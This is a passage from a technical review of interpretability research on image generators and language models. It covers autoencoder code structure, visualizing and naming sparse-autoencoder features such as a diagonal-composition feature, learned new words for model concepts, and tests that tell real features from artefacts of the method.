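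When Santamaria and colleagues trained small VAEs with three channels on photographs, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours, as Rolinek's account predicts. But plain autoencoders with three channels did the same even though they add no noise, and Rolinek's account does not explain why. With more channels, the colours were mixed across them.

More recent work looks for assumptions about how factors change the picture. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on what we observe instead of by how often their values occur. They prove that several conditions of this kind identify groups of factors even when the factors are correlated. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes both that small changes in different factors change the picture in directions at right angles to each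 other and that every combination of factor values is possible.

The ball example shows what each condition contributes. Let a be the change in the pixels when size increases slightly, and b the change when brightness does, and suppose a and b are at right angles with lengths 3 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the changes are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Their dot product is ½(9 − 1) = 4, so they are no longer at right angles. If a and b had the same length, the dot product would be 0 and the right-angle condition wouldn't rule out the rotation. The other condition can help in that case. If size and brightness each run from 0 to 1, their possible values fill a square, which becomes a diamond on the rotated axes. In the diamond, the range of one number depends on the other, so some combinations are impossible.

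Neither condition depends on words, so in principle both could identify a factor that has no name. It is less clear whether photographs satisfy them. According to the paper, factors may be correlated as long as exceptions can occur, such as a heated room at high altitude. But the droop of a dog's ears can't vary in a picture without a dog, and much of the detail in photographs likewise depends on a particular object being present.

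### Codes aligned with other vision models

Since 2025, several developers have stopped relying on reconstruction to organise the code and have borrowed the organisation from pretrained vision models. Their aim is to help diffusion models learn. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignTok*, start with DINOv2:

1. They keep DINOv2 fixed and train a small network to compress its 1,024 numbers at each position to 32, along with a decoder that draws the picture.
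2. They train all the parts together to capture finer detail, with a penalty if the code moves too far from its earlier values.
3. They fix the code and train only the decoder.

To see how much the penalty matters, they tested whether a simple linear classifier could read the ImageNet class from the code. They also varied the weight of the penalty. Higher decibel values mean more accurate reconstruction:

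| Weight of the penalty | Class read correctly | Reconstruction accuracy (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 26.3 |
| 1 | 35.1% | 25.6 |
| 5 | 40.6% | 23.7 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 22.6 |

The typical pixel error rises only from about 4.8 to 5.2 per cent of the brightness range between the top two rows, yet the class becomes almost four times as easy to read by this measure. Reconstruction error alone would hardly distinguish these two codes, although they are organised very differently.

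Chen, Han and colleagues reached a similar result with a plain autoencoder that has no KL term. They hid 40 to 60 per cent of each picture's patches and trained extra decoders to predict three things for the hidden parts: DINOv2's features, a caption-trained model's features, and a hand-designed description of edges. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, ImageNet classes formed separate clusters, whereas the classes overlapped in the codes of ordinary autoencoders. Diffusion models also learned faster from codes in which classes were easier to read.

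Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, confirmed that better reconstruction doesn't by itself lead to better generated pictures. They trained their autoencoder for three other properties: its codes have a spatial structure that matches a pretrained model's, neighbouring codes produce similar pictures, and pictures with similar content have codes that are grouped together. Having neighbouring codes produce similar pictures could also help interpreters, because a small step along a direction would be less likely to change the picture abruptly.

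These codes are easier to read because a classifier can extract named classes from them. This helps someone who wants to know whether a code represents a dog, but it doesn't make single numbers meaningful or help with properties that have no label. Alignment also brings in whatever is hard to interpret about the pretrained model, and Colin and colleagues found that people had trouble interpreting DINOv2's features.

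The code of Chen, Han and colleagues is harder to inspect in another respect, because it consists of 128 lists of numbers that don't correspond to places in the picture. An interpreter therefore can't display a channel as a small image or see directly where it is active. Ross and colleagues' slider task could test whether people can work with aligned codes, but each code has thousands of numbers, so someone would first have to choose which directions the sliders control.

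## How can an unnamed feature be shown, described and given a name?

After finding a direction in a generator's activations or an autoencoder's code, an interpreter still has to show other people what it represents. In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski gave an example where success depended mostly on the choice of method. They studied feature 9984 of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which other researchers had fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles.

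The feature's top-activating images have no object or texture in common, and steering with it produces a greyish-beige pattern of strokes that isn't much help either. But when the researchers optimized pictures to activate the feature, they got delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. They could then see that the top-activating images were all arranged along the same diagonal, which they thought nobody would have noticed from those images alone.

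Painters and photographers already talk about diagonal composition, so this feature isn't strictly nameless. But like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, it went unnamed in the model until someone recognized the pattern.

### Optimizing a picture inside a diffusion model

Feature visualization is harder in a latent diffusion model than in a classifier, because the network runs many times and expects a noisy code as its input. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call their version latent visualization by optimization. It works like this:

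1. They run the model on its training pictures and record the 20 most active features at each of 1,000 time steps. For each feature they pick up to three steps, at least 100 apart, at which it makes this list most often. Each chosen step gets its own visualization.
2. They generate a starting picture by steering with the feature, at 500 times its highest recorded activation, during the steps at which it is normally active.
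3. They mix fresh noise into the code of this picture, in the proportion the network expects at the chosen step.
4. They calculate how each number in the code affects the feature's activation, then adjust the code to raise it. After 100 rounds of steps 3 and 4, which take about a minute, they decode the result.

Optimizing the code is about ten times faster than optimizing pixels, and it avoids checkerboard patterns that the autoencoder can introduce. But the optimizer can push the code to values that the decoder seldom met in training, and the decoder then produces glaring, overexposed colours. Most numbers in a normal code lie between −3 and 3, with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. The researchers therefore added two penalties:

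range penalty = average of max(|z| − 3, 0)²

moment penalty = |mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|

In a code of two numbers, 2.5 and 5, only the 5 is out of range, by 2, so the range penalty is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A code with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a moment penalty of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

To reduce the fine noise that feature visualization tends to produce, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled the code slightly at random in every round, so that a pattern had to work in more than one position. They also damped the finest detail in each adjustment.

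### How far to trust the diagonal strokes

The strokes appeared at every time step the researchers chose for this feature and from different random seeds. They also match something visible in the real dataset images that activate the feature most strongly. This match is the best evidence for the description, because the optimizer played no part in producing those images. However, the researchers made all these judgements by eye, and several details of the method weaken them.

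The choice of settings may have contributed to the diagonal strokes in the images for feature 9984. The researchers tuned the method on the first 30 SAE features, so they didn't tune it to make feature 9984 look good. But one of those 30, feature 15, also produced diagonal strokes, and they favoured several settings partly because they made those strokes smoother or clearer. Perhaps both features respond to diagonals, or perhaps the settings encourage diagonal strokes in general. The researchers also describe the scope of their study as the first 30 features, so it is unclear how they chose feature 9984.

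The result also depends on the starting picture. When the researchers started from random noise, every SAE feature they tried produced an image indistinguishable from noise. For feature 9984, the steered starting picture already contained strokes, so the optimizer may have added only their colour and direction. Feature 10331 produced clear human figures at two time steps, but at a third it produced a plain image much like the starting picture.

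Naming a feature from a single visualization is risky. The visualization of feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd with weak penalties but like cables with stronger ones, and the feature's top-activating images also contained cables.

The optimized picture for feature 9984 produced an activation of 10.6 at its best time step and 7 to 8 at the others, while the highest values in normal operation were 3 to 4. Such inputs don't occur in ordinary use, and the network's response to them may not show what the feature does at normal levels. The polysemantic animal-parts channel described earlier also reached about three times its usual range, so high activation doesn't distinguish the two cases. They differ in that only feature 9984 gave a consistent picture.

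Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute that difference to the SAE. Their explanation is plausible, but they used different penalties and steering strengths for channels than for SAE features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution.

A simple test would be to mirror the top-activating images from left to right, which reverses the diagonal but keeps the objects, colours and textures the same. The feature's activation should drop if it responds to this particular diagonal, but hardly change if it responds to busy strokes or an overlooked texture.

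### What a gallery leaves open

Most researchers show a feature with a gallery of the images that activate it most, and small decisions about how to build the gallery affect what people see in it. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion transformers, finds the position in each picture where the feature is most active and cuts out a patch around it. It takes at most one patch from each picture, so that a single photograph can't fill the gallery. Patches are good for showing an eagle's beak but would probably be useless for feature 9984, because a patch doesn't show how the whole picture is arranged.

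For each feature it displays, *DifFRACT* (2026) shows the five prompts that activate it most, and adds maps of where it is active and its average activation at each of four denoising steps. But it displays only 256 of 49,152 features, selected using a score that is higher for features with sharp, strong peaks. These are about half a per cent of the features, and probably the easiest to understand.

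Even a well-made gallery can be misread. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but also "running", "white" or "dinner". *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turned this puzzle into a test for AI models. If a picture has n visual properties, and a concept can be any combination of one or more of them, that single picture is compatible with 2ⁿ − 1 concepts.

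If a picture that activates feature 9984 shows a butterfly, consists of painted dots and has its contents arranged along a diagonal, the feature could represent any one of these properties or a combination of them, which gives seven possible readings. If a picture with the same butterfly and dots but an upright arrangement does not activate the feature, this rules out "butterfly", "dots" and "butterfly made of dots". The four remaining readings all include the diagonal. If a watercolour of a leaning tower also activates the feature, only "diagonal" remains.

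This reasoning works only if the viewer thinks of the diagonal as a property. Ogata and colleagues gave models one example of a concept and a few counter-examples, then asked which new pictures belonged. When told that the answer would be a shape, a texture or a pattern, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.90 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. Both did worst on patterns, at about 0.82 and 0.81. Being told the three categories helped both models substantially. An automatic labeller may need this kind of hint most when a feature's category is unknown, but then nobody can provide it.

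### Pairs, paintbrushes and working descriptions

Counter-examples are most useful when they differ from the example in one respect. A researcher can make such a pair by running a generator twice with the same noise and prompt, once normally and once with the feature removed or strengthened. Any difference between the two pictures is an effect of the feature. The viewer can then look for a single change instead of working out what nine unrelated pictures have in common.

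A pair made by steering shows only a feature's effects, which for feature 9984 were drab strokes with no consistent diagonal. To show what causes the feature to activate, the researcher has to change the input and measure the activation, as in the mirror test or the earlier example of a leafy tree and a lace curtain. A complete demonstration would include both kinds of pair.

Surkov and colleagues' online demonstration for Stable Diffusion XL lets people learn what a feature does by trying it. A user generates a picture, selects a feature as a brush and paints it onto part of the picture, choosing how strongly to apply it and at which steps. A separate "feature icon" shows how the chosen brush works. The suggested brushes include "tiger stripes", "fur" and "twilight blur". A user can guess what "tiger stripes" will do, but probably has to try "twilight blur" to know what it means.

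Painting lets people test a guess immediately on a picture they choose. It suits local properties better than properties of the whole composition, which people can't paint onto just one area. The developers warn that "not all brushes mix well with all images".

When pictures aren't enough, a researcher can describe what a feature does without saying what it looks like. For feature 9984, the description might begin: "active when the contents of the picture run from top left to bottom right; produces its strongest response at time step 301 of 1,000; adds greyish strokes when strengthened". It should also cover what happens when the feature is removed and which later features depend on it. Olah and colleagues' tests of curve detectors amounted to such a description. This kind of description is useful even if no one can put the appearance into words, and other researchers can check each part.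 But someone could read it all and still not recognise a new example, so it works best alongside pictures.

### The argument for new words

If people can see a property and describe what it does, they can also make up a word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and it treats interpretability as communication between the two. It argues that interpretability needs new words to teach machines human concepts and to teach people machine concepts. It recommends making up these words, as people do when they keep needing to refer to something new.

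The paper argues that a feature needs a name even though it may always be possible to describe it in existing words, because long descriptions are hard to build on. English speakers can combine "house" with other words to get "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they could hardly do if they had to define a house each time. A named feature could be combined with other words in the same way, as in a request for "a harbour at dusk, with less 9984".

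The paper also argues that familiar names mislead. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the unit measures what people mean by sentiment. A new label would remind researchers that it may differ in ways they haven't discovered. "Diagonal composition" could mislead in the same way, by suggesting that feature 9984 responds to everything an art teacher would describe that way.

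The paper cites work on the chess program AlphaZero to show that people can learn a machine's concepts. Researchers extracted concepts from the program that were new to human players and taught them to four leading grandmasters. This is good evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. But it doesn't show that learners need a word for them, and the grandmasters already had years of experience with closely related ideas. According to the paper, a new word succeeds only if the concept lies just beyond what the learner already understands.

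Its own experiment in communicating from machine to person was small. The researchers trained a new word to stand for answers that the language model Gemma itself rated highly. Gemma's average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.2 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were extremely not good in this sense instead of extremely good.

### Asking a model what its new word means

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a language model can explain a word it has learned. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to a small version of Gemma and adjusted only that word's embedding, using 2,100 examples. In each example, a question ended with a request for a "[new word] answer" and the reply had some property, such as being one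 sentence long. The examples did not include a description of the property.

Next they asked the model what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. They collected synonyms, and they also put twelve open-ended questions to the model and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one description. To check these, they used what they call plug-in evaluation: they put the synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the answers moved towards the training examples:

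score = (result − ordinary result) / (training examples − ordinary result)

Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. In an early trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average fell to 15.8 sentences. That is 65 per cent of the way from the ordinary average to the training average, or (15.8 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9). The word also shortened answers from Gemini, a different model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they work on models but make no sense to people.

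The main results cover seven properties:

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Long descriptions often worked about as well as the new word, even though the model never saw a definition. In the one exception, the model learned to fill its answers with "like", but its description recovered only a third of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this was partly because the replies themselves contained "like" and the stronger model detected it. A model can therefore use a concept reliably and still fail to describe it.

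A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The description for wrong answers was a set of instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, to refuse, or to make spelling mistakes. A judge will mark such answers as wrong, which explains the 127 per cent score, but the instructions would give a reader a poor idea of the training examples. The word "lack" passes the same test but means almost nothing to people. Plug-in evaluation measures whether words have the right effect on the model, so someone still has to check separately whether they give people the right idea. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

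All seven properties can also be described in ordinary English, so the new words weren't strictly needed. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared a learned word with a plain instruction in another model. For short answers, the two were almost equal, at 95.5 per cent for the word and 94.8 for the instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 85.7 per cent against 69.2 for the word. When asked to describe the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes made up words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these may be failed attempts to write the learned word.

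Hewitt and colleagues tested one property that has an exact numerical definition but is hard to describe in words. They trained a word for answers that were more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. With the learned word, the model produced suitable answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, with 92 per cent against 74 for the learned word. So the learned word helped where examples alone didn't make the concept clear, which is the situation an interpreter faces with an unnamed feature.

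### Learning a word from a few pictures

For image generators, the idea of learning a word is older. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which learns an embedding for something shown in three to five pictures, such as a particular teapot or an artist's style. The method adds a placeholder word to prompts such as "A photo of S*". It then looks for the embedding v that lets the generator remove noise from those pictures most accurately:

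v* = the v that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_net(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here ε_net is the network's prediction of the noise ε, and c(v) is the text encoder's output for the prompt containing the new word. The generator was also trained to reduce this error, but now only v changes while the generator and text encoder stay fixed. Learning one word took about two hours. Users can then put it in new sentences, such as "an oil painting of S*".

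Gal and colleagues also tested how well ordinary language could replace the learned word. They showed people four pictures of an object and asked for a description from which an artist could recreate it, in up to 12 words or up to 30. Pictures generated from these captions resembled the object less than those generated with the learned word. People mentioned the most prominent features but left out finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot, and a mug shaped like a skull was hard to describe at all. The learned word's embedding captured details that even the 30-word captions missed, although the method was still poor at reproducing precise shapes.

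A learned embedding can serve as a name for the generator, but *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that people can't read such vectors. This is one reason researchers also search for prompts made of real words. Some of those methods adjust the vectors freely before converting them to text, and often end up with vectors that don't correspond to any real word.

Learned words also combine badly with other words, although the ability to combine them was one of the main reasons for having them. Gal and colleagues found that the closer a learned embedding is to those of ordinary words, the easier it is to use in new sentences, but the less detail it captures. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, traced much of the problem to the length of the embeddings, which is about 0.4 for ordinary words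 in the text encoder but often exceeds 20 for learned ones. If a prompt uses a learned word for a dog to request a painting of it in a Santa hat, the image may show the dog without the hat.

The text encoder adds information about each word's position to the word's embedding, then rescales the sum to a standard size. If the position information has a length of 0.1, it is a quarter as long as an ordinary embedding but only a two-hundredth as long as a learned embedding of length 20, so rescaling almost erases it. Later layers also have trouble changing the direction of such a long vector. Kim and colleagues fixed the length at a normal value and learned only the direction, which made the generator follow the rest of the prompt better while keeping the subject about as recognisable.

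Textual inversion starts with images a person has chosen, so it doesn't discover features. But a researcher could try it on the top-activating images of feature 9984. If the resulting word produced diagonal arrangements of harbours and bicycles, and these pictures activated the feature, the researcher could use the word to control it. People would still have to look at the pictures to learn what the word meant.

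### When a coined name is worth having

A new name can mislead people if they see it only with a few pictures. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 90 objects, some familiar and some invented, and altered the pictures step by step. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of whether the name still applied. Changes of shape made them less willing to apply the name than changes of texture did, in line with decades of research on how children learn words. AI models showed the same tendency but applied the names more broadly than people did. Someone who sees feature 9984's gallery under the heading "dax" will therefore probably look for an object with a certain shape, which is the wrong kind of thing. The name needs a hint about its category, or contrasting pairs that make the category obvious.

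Some names give a rough idea of what activates a feature. A reader who knows what spatial frequency is can roughly predict from the name "high-low frequency detector" which new pictures will activate the unit, but can't do so from "Frobnoloid" or "9984". Such labels are still convenient for referring to a feature while researchers study it, but having one doesn't mean that anybody understands the feature.

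Researchers could test whether a name helps people understand a feature by showing two groups the same examples and contrasting pairs, giving one group a coined name with a short definition and the other only a number. Both groups would then predict how strongly new pictures activate the feature, including pictures with middling activations, which earlier studies found much harder to predict than the extremes. If the group with the name predicted better, they would have learned something from the name and definition that they hadn't learned from the pictures. If the groups did equally well, the name would only be a more convenient label than the number. The researchers could repeat the test a week later, because a name might help people remember a property even if it didn't help them see it.

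## How can a real feature be told from an artefact of the method?

Even after people have agreed on a name for feature 9984, it could be a by-product of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Training fills an SAE's dictionary with directions whether or not the model has that many features, and people looking for a pattern in nine pictures can often find one.

### What "real" can mean

"Real" can mean that a property is present in the data, that the model represents it, or that the model uses it. Diagonal compositions are present in the data, since some pictures have them and others don't. A model represents them if some direction in its activations tracks them. The model uses them if later layers depend on that direction, so that changing the activation along it changes the picture.

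A feature can be real in one of these senses but not another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the features presumably came from patterns in the data. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates what activates a feature in a language model from how the feature affects the output. Features that scored well on the input side were relatively poor for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

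An artefact is a direction that exists only because of the method, such as the size of the dictionary or the penalty on using many features at once. The double curve feature that Gorton found in InceptionV1 was probably an artefact, since it faded when she strengthened the penalty.

### Why a fitting name counts as evidence

A name can serve as an informal check on whether a feature is real, because it comes from outside the method. The word "snout" existed long before InceptionV1, so if the pictures that activate a unit all show snouts, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

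Checking whether a feature has a name is more useful when fewer artefacts seem to have one. Suppose that 60 per cent of real features have a fitting name, and that 10 per cent of artefacts seem to have one by luck. Finding a name then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 6 (60/10), and finding none multiplies them by 0.44 (40/90). If half of all candidates are real, a feature with a name has an 86 per cent chance of being real, and one without a name has a 31 per cent chance.

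Suppose that only 20 per cent of an image generator's real features have names, compared with 10 per cent of artefacts. Finding a name then doubles the odds that a candidate is real, and finding none multiplies them by 80/90, or 0.89. The chance that a nameless candidate is real falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. In such a model, the lack of a name gives a researcher no good reason to discard a feature and no evidence that it is real, so another kind of test is needed.

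### Hiding known features in made-up data

One test is to build artificial activations from features the researcher chose, train an SAE on those activations and see whether it finds the features. The chosen features have no names, so the test doesn't favour features that are easy to name.

Korznikov and colleagues made test data by taking 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and adding up about 20 of them at a time. In one version, every feature was equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Each SAE had 3,200 directions and used about 20 at once, exactly matching the data, which nobody can arrange for a real model.

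They scored each true feature f by its closest match among the SAE's directions d_j:

recovery(f) = the largest value of cos(f, d_j) over all j

If f is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the SAE has only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the recovery score is 0.8.

With unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but they recovered very different shares of the true features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every example, recovered 43 per cent. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of examples; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature; and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK brought only 3 of the 3,200 features above a score of 0.8.

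The SAEs found almost only the most common features. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the others. In an image generator, the dictionary could therefore miss a rare visual detail even when reconstruction looks good.

The test is also harsh. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. When 20 features are active, the other 19 together add a disturbance of about √19 × 0.1 = 0.44 along any one of them, nearly half the size of the signal. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would be even harder, since real features are also correlated. But real models have more dimensions to spread features over.

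*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features are arranged in hierarchies. A "child" feature can be active only when its "parent" is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. Two children of the same parent can't be active together. The SAEs had only 4,096 directions because the researchers assume that real models also have more features than any SAE can represent.

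They treated each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true feature's appearances that it catches. The best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers averaged 0.974, so the SAEs missed some of the information that was there, but the classifiers were trained with correct labels, which a researcher doesn't have for an unnamed feature.

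Again, the SAEs with the best reconstruction did not have the best features. One type, Matching Pursuit, chooses its directions one at a time. Crowding the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but made its features worse.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on this benchmark. TopK did best and Matryoshka did poorly, whereas Matryoshka led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which didn't include plain TopK. The two teams used different measures of recovery and possibly different training settings, so neither result shows that one type is best. Both tests also assume that features are straight-line directions. An SAE could therefore pass and still fail on a real generator, though failing even under this assumption is a reason to doubt it.

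The same shape can appear in pictures at many angles, and an ordinary SAE may need a separate direction for each one. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this with artificial features that change direction when the input rotates. An SAE that learned each feature once, along with a rule for rotating it, recovered the true features better than an ordinary SAE when there were many of them, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. They also trained SAEs on small image autoencoders that had learned to reproduce pictures of simple shapes, and the rotation-aware SAEs gave the most useful features for identifying the shapes and their positions. A family of features in a generator that differ only in angle may therefore reflect the SAE more than the generator.

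The mostly dead SAE on FLUX was one sign that, in image generators too, an SAE can reconstruct well despite having a poor dictionary. *D-Scope* reports on 150 SAEs trained on two fast diffusion transformers. One of these SAEs explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using only 1.5 per cent of its features.

### Comparing with partly random SAEs

Researchers can estimate how often artefacts get fitting names by building SAEs that are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues did this for two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three kinds of SAE:

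- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, and the thresholds and dictionary learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

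To score interpretability, one language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. Half of the new texts activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

For probing, the researchers tested how well the single best feature could identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. For causal editing, they swapped features between words to change one fact and leave others alone. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while its people still speak French. These results are for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, in one layer of Gemma:

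| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. Across all the layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though the differences were often small.

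The soft-frozen directions can also move partway from their random starting points towards true features. Let r be a random starting direction and f a true feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, r and f are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the rule, since its cosine with r is 0.8, yet its cosine with f is 0.6, which may be enough to pick up f fairly well. When the researchers tightened the rule to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with f, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. This freedom to move therefore explains part of the baselines' success, but not all.

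The frozen encoder, by contrast, cannot learn what activates each feature, yet about 30 per cent of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. If many artefacts get descriptions that fit this well, a fitting description is weaker evidence than it seems. Named features therefore need further tests too, which narrows the gap between them and unnamed ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

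Testing one feature at a time may distinguish trained features from random ones better than the editing test, which lets an algorithm choose which features to swap. With 73,728 directions available, the algorithm can combine even random ones into many useful changes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how well people or models could explain a single feature's effect on the output. The effects of trained SAE features became easier to explain in later layers, while those of random features stayed uninterpretable even there.

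### Has anyone tried this on image models?

Korznikov and colleagues repeated part of the check on CLIP. They compared trained SAEs from four layers with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. They judged the features by eye, without scoring them, from photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

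In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested an existing score on SAEs for CLIP. The score measures the similarity of the pictures that strongly activate a feature. It hardly changed when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one, or even with random activations. This weakens the case that the diffusion features GPT-4o couldn't caption are real, because that case rested partly on how similar their pictures were. An untrained SAE would have been a stricter comparison there than random pictures or single neurons.

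Surkov and colleagues include a case study of "random features" in SDXL Turbo. They picked these trained features without looking at them, by taking the first and last few in each dictionary. This guards against presenting only the best examples, but it doesn't show what a random direction would look like.

No published study appears to have tried the three partly random SAEs on an image generator. A simple experiment would be to train them on the same activations as an ordinary SAE, show people features from all four without saying which was which, and run the same steering tests on each.

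### How reliable are the scores?

A comparison with a baseline is only as reliable as the score it uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for SAEs on language models, five times each on the same SAE. Any difference between runs of a test was therefore noise, and Chanin used these differences to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before noise is an unlikely explanation.

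For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, so the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and partly random SAEs would be too small to trust from single runs, although they averaged over three. For the interpretability score, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 there is more likely to be real.

Two of the tests had worse problems. One trains a classifier on biased examples, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the features linked to gender. The other removes the features most important for one category and checks whether this reduces recognition of that category more than recognition of others. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

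Chanin also tried the tests on artificial data, where he could build a perfect SAE from the true features. At its standard setting, the bias test ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. He advises against using either test.

The most reliable metric was a version of probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of 5, but even this had difficulty distinguishing similar SAEs. It also tests only named concepts, so its score would go up if a change to an SAE sharpened its features for professions and languages but lost a hundred features that nobody had labelled.

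### Pictures that differ in one property

Klotz and colleagues developed a stricter test for vision models. They used an image generator to edit photographs so that each edited version differed from the original in one annotated property. The first set has 2,933 pairs of original and edited photographs, covering 43 properties. For example, a bird's breast might change from plain to spotted while its pose and background stay the same. The second set has 2,534 pairs in which the edit removes one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from the scene.

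The test has two stages. Using ordinary photographs with annotations, an algorithm finds up to three SAE features whose combined activity best matches each property. The researchers then check whether those features respond to the edit:

score = (net share of pairs in which the added property's features switch on) − (net share in which the removed property's features switch on)

Suppose a plain breast becomes spotted in 100 pairs. The features for "spotted" switch on in 50 pairs and off in 5, a net share of 0.45. The features for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 40, a net share of −0.30. The score is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75.

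Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, while trained SAEs scored clearly higher. This makes the test more convincing than most, although an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a partly random one. The test also revealed a problem that matching alone would have missed. As TopK dictionaries grew, their features matched the bird annotations better but responded much less to the edits. The larger dictionaries probably contained more features for things that only correlate with a property, such as the usual background of a spotted bird.

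But the test can confirm only features that match annotated concepts, because the algorithm needs labels showing which photographs have a property before it can find the matching features. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they suspect that some of the unmatched features represent low-level or background properties that matter to the model. The test doesn't assess such features, so a missing match doesn't show that they are artefacts.

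Paired pictures can still help with unnamed features if the researcher starts from the feature and makes the edit without a label. Mirroring a picture, as in the test suggested for feature 9984, needs only a rule for moving pixels. A painter could also alter a picture to remove whatever the pictures in the feature's gallery seem to share, and other people could check that nothing else had changed. A response in the right direction would show that the model represents the property, but not that the model uses it.

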